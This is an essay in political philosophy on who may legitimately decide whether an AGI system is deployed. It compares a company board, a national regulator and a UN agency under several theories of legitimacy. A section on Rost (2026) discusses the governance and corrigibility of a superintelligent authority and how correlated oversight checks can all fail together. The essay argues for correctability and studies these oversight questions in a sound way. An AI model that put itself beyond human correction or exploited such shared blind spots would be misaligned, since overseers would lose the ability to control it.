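The board does worst on democratic accounts, because most people who would bear the risk have no part in choosing it. *Lecture I* (2024) asks on what basis AI laboratories should consider themselves "democratically authorised" to pursue such a disruptive technology, and whether democratic societies want these systems at all. By the time a board considers deployment, the company has already acted on its own answer to the second question. California's law lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but requiring a company to publish a safety plan falls far short of authorising it to decide how much risk the public should bear.

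The choice between the regulator and the UN agency depends on who is entitled to a say. The regulator has the stronger claim to decide if only citizens are entitled to one, but if everyone at risk is, an American regulator would leave out about 96% of them. A UN agency would represent more people, though very unequally. With one vote per country, a citizen of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would have roughly 140,000 times the weight of a citizen of India. Many of the governments voting would also be undemocratic.

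The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* argues that global democracy is probably unworkable for now, because countries have very different stakes and bargaining power and there are no global political parties. It suggests a weaker principle, that an international body is legitimate to the extent that highly representative states consent to it after fair negotiation and the body does not systematically undermine basic human interests and rights. A UN agency could gain some legitimacy this way, and it is the only one of the three bodies that would give foreigners any formal say.

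### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, look for a standard between full global democracy and the simple consent of states. They reject state consent as sufficient because a dictatorship cannot pass on legitimacy that it lacks, and because a weak country may have no realistic alternative to joining. Their "Complex Standard" has five parts:

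- Democratic states that respect rights consent to the institution on an ongoing basis. Without that consent there is a strong presumption against it, though a few states may refuse.
- The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no practical alternative would do much better.
- It has integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals.
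- It gives outsiders the information they need to judge it, and lets them challenge its goals and the terms on which it is accountable.

The UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq illustrates a failure of integrity. It was supposed to let Iraq sell oil to buy food under strict controls, but more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. Buchanan and Keohane treat the human rights, benefit and integrity conditions as matters of degree. They would allow exceptions if an institution did something vital and had the means and will to correct its faults, and if the alternatives were grim.

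An institution that persistently withholds information has been compared to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer can reasonably suspect the worst without knowing what is wrong. By this reasoning, Anthropic's refusal to show a British parliamentary committee METR's unredacted report counts only slightly against the company, because it was a single refusal and METR had already seen the material.

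The board meets the standard least well in the case of the AGI system, although boards are highly accountable to their investors. The World Bank has traditionally answered to its largest donors in a similar way, and neither arrangement ensures that anyone considers the other people affected. The regulator can already enforce its decisions, and legislators, courts and journalists can examine them. The UN agency would be better placed to protect foreigners, but the United States has said it will not cede authority over AI to international bodies. An agency that could not inspect American companies would do little good.

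An American refusal would not necessarily be decisive. Buchanan and Keohane say that if a democracy is waging an unjust war, its opposition could hardly delegitimise an institution meant to restrain such wars. Someone who thought American companies were imposing an unjust risk on the world could say the same of American opposition to an AI agency. If the agency also gained expert inspectors, it could have a stronger claim to decide than the regulator.

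### Choosing between theories of legitimacy

The table ranks the three bodies using the invented figures and the assumptions above. Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for global institutions, so applying it to a board and a national regulator goes beyond its intended use.

| Body | Service conception | Equal say for everyone at risk | Complex Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | 1 | 3 | 3 |
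| National regulator | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| UN agency | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each account ranks a different body first, so people who want to use legitimacy to choose the body must first choose a theory of legitimacy. If the theories count equally, the regulator looks like a natural compromise, because it beats the board on two of the three accounts and the UN agency on two. But a committed democrat would not accept that Raz's theory deserves the same weight as hers, and a further principle for weighting the theories would need its own defence.

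Buchanan and Keohane want a standard that people with different moral views can share, and they warn people against supporting only the institution they consider morally best. Their proposal can help people cooperate without full agreement. But because it is a minimum standard, more than one body could meet it.

The accounts agree more about which bodies lack the right to decide than about which have it. The power to impose a decision is not enough to make it legitimate under any of them. Raz requires an authority to act on the reasons that apply to its subjects, democratic accounts require it to treat them as equals, and the Complex Standard requires it to respect their basic rights. A board that put its shareholders' profits ahead of strangers' lives would fail all three requirements.

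Secrecy is nearly as hard to defend. Lazar requires explanation, and under the Complex Standard, persistent secrecy is a sign of illegitimacy. Raz wrote, in a passage Kirby quotes, that "to exist authorities must be knowable", meaning that people must be able to find out whether a body meets the conditions. Kirby also finds support for the opposite view elsewhere in Raz's work. Still, if nobody outside a board could check its record, the board would lose its strongest claim to authority, which is that it judges better than others.

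### When the authority is itself an AI

Each account assumes that people can judge how well an authority governs. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what happens if they cannot because the authority is a superintelligent system. Rost runs an organisation that studies the governance of such systems and declares this as a competing interest.

Rost builds a test with six dimensions, and an arrangement that fails on any of them is inadequate. Most of the dimensions come from existing work on human institutions. Legitimacy, subsidiarity and non-domination draw on Mattias Kumm's principles for authority beyond the state. Accountability comes from Mark Bovens, who divides it into transparency, having to answer to a forum, and sanctions. Resilience comes from Francis Fukuyama's work on how institutions decay. Rost takes the sixth dimension, corrigibility,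 from AI safety research. It means that people can correct a system or shut it down.

Rost first applies each dimension to an existing institution where experts know more than their overseers. The last column of the table gives the result for a superintelligent authority.

| Dimension | Existing case | Finding | Superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for decisions | Software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending | A court allowed it with warnings, though its workings were secret | Fails; needs new theory |
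| Accountability | Central banks | Published minutes, testimony and appointments act as separate checks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | Time limits can work, but emergency powers tend to grow | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: people can contest and control its power | The European Commission | Many formal checks, but weak political competition | Fails; needs new theory |
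| Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU bills | Objections force a review but do not bind the Commission | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience: its failure does not spread | Financial regulation after 2008 | More safeguards, but weak global enforcement | Fails; better design might help |

The findings on existing bodies are mixed. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to an EU bill on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the bill lacked support among member governments. In Rome, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned, well within the six-month limit. Rost attributes such restraint partly to the community's ability to punish a dictator who stayed on.

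The superintelligent authority Rost imagines has a fairly modest job, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and national governments keep every power they have not delegated. People can override it and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that it tries to do its job, so the failures do not depend on it turning against people.

It still fails on legitimacy, because citizens could not follow its reasons even with full access to them. It fails on non-domination because it could interfere arbitrarily in people's lives and they could not effectively stop it, even if it behaved kindly. It would strain subsidiarity because legislatures would keep giving more work to a body that did everything better, and a crisis could extend its powers further. Relying on one system for everything would also create a single point of failure.

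Rost's most useful finding is that checks can fail together. Suppose a central bank faces three checks, and each misses a bad decision 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if they all depend on the same ability to understand the decision, all three could miss it up to 20% of the time, which is 25 times as often. This matters for bodies run by people too. If the national regulator could test the AGI system only with tools the company supplied, one flaw in those tools could mislead the regulator, the legislators who question it and the courts that review its orders.

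Parts of the argument are weaker. Critics could say that a framework taken from democratic theory was bound to reject a superintelligent ruler. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, which is a fair answer. But Rost also defines a "radical" gap in ability as one that leaves overseers unable to judge the authority well enough for the usual mechanisms to work, so those mechanisms fail almost by definition. The paper leaves open the factual question of how large a gap would have that effect.

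Rost argues that legitimacy and non-domination need new theory because philosophers developed the existing ideas for rulers whose thinking their subjects could follow. For legitimacy, this argument may demand more understanding than people need. Few citizens can follow a central bank's economic models, but they can understand why the bank exists, what its target is and whether it has met it. People might similarly accept a superintelligent system's rulings if they could check the results. Rost allows that this could work where people can assess outcomes, and that the failure of the existing ideas would become a technical problem if researchers could make the system's reasoning intelligible. But deployment decisions are a hard case because their results may become clear only after a disaster.

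Existing theory already seems to give a clear answer on non-domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. It follows that nobody should create a superintelligent authority that people cannot control. Only those who want to permit one anyway need new theory. Rost acknowledges that the result might change if several systems checked one another, since the paper covers only a single system.

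The framework would not settle the choice between the board, the regulator and the UN agency either. Rost accepts that no existing institution fully satisfies all six dimensions, so a strict application would probably exclude all three bodies. More than one could qualify if the framework were applied leniently.

### If only effectiveness matters

One could argue that whoever would decide best should decide, because so much is at stake. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume held a broad version of this view: a state generally has authority if it provides enough peace and public benefit. The argument is strong when a wrong decision could kill millions of people, because the board's ten-point advantage over the regulator would then matter far more than an unfair procedure.

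But the board's 90% record depended on everyone agreeing which decisions were right, and Waldron's point was that people need a procedure because they disagree. A good record with weaker systems also may not carry over to AGI.

Even an accurate record of a body's effectiveness would leave out part of what people object to. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that power must be used for justified ends, through proper procedures, and by those with the authority to use it. A.&nbsp;John Simmons gives the example of a state that annexes part of its neighbour and then governs it well. Most people would still think the annexation wrong. Effectiveness therefore works better as a minimum requirement, and as a reason to choose between bodies that meet the other conditions.

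### If computing power decides anyway

Another objection is that discussing the right to decide is pointless because whoever controls the most computing power will do as they like. This view resembles realism in international relations, which holds that states mainly seek an advantage over one another and cooperate only superficially. The concentration of AI supercomputers in the United States makes the objection more plausible.

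Even if whoever controls the computers will decide, that doesn't give anyone else a duty to accept the decision. The prediction is also too simple. Companies own many of the computers, yet the US government made one company disable two models worldwide. The order worked because company staff and officials treated the government as entitled to give it. Power therefore depends partly on beliefs about legitimacy, at least within a country.

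The objection is stronger between countries. A UN agency that neither the United States nor China would obey is not feasible, however fair its procedures. But power rules out fewer options than realists might suppose, since both countries could still sign a treaty, set up separate regulators or leave the decision to companies.

### If there is no time

The need for speed and decisiveness seems to count against inclusive procedures. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that democratic responses are often confused or late, and says that democracies succeed by "muddling through". That approach is of little help if the company wants to deploy its AGI system next week and a decision is needed before then.

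However, a society can take its time deciding who may act in an emergency if it does so beforehand, as Rome did with its rules on dictators. A legislature could likewise debate for a year which official may halt a deployment, and that official could then halt one in an afternoon. Companies are also partly responsible for the shortage of time, because they choose when to train and release their systems.

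Urgency can also become an excuse for concentrating power, and modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies. Lazar warns in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* that dealing with the risks of AGI creates pressure to centralise authority, which could prevent the worst outcomes but badly damage liberal democratic values.

A lack of time is a better argument for letting officials delay a system quickly than for letting them deploy it quickly, because they can lift a mistaken delay but can't recall a system that thousands of people have already downloaded. Delay can also harm people, for example if the system would have produced a vaccine sooner. The power to halt a deployment should therefore expire after a fixed period unless a body with a broader mandate renews it, and somebody would have to choose that body before the first emergency.
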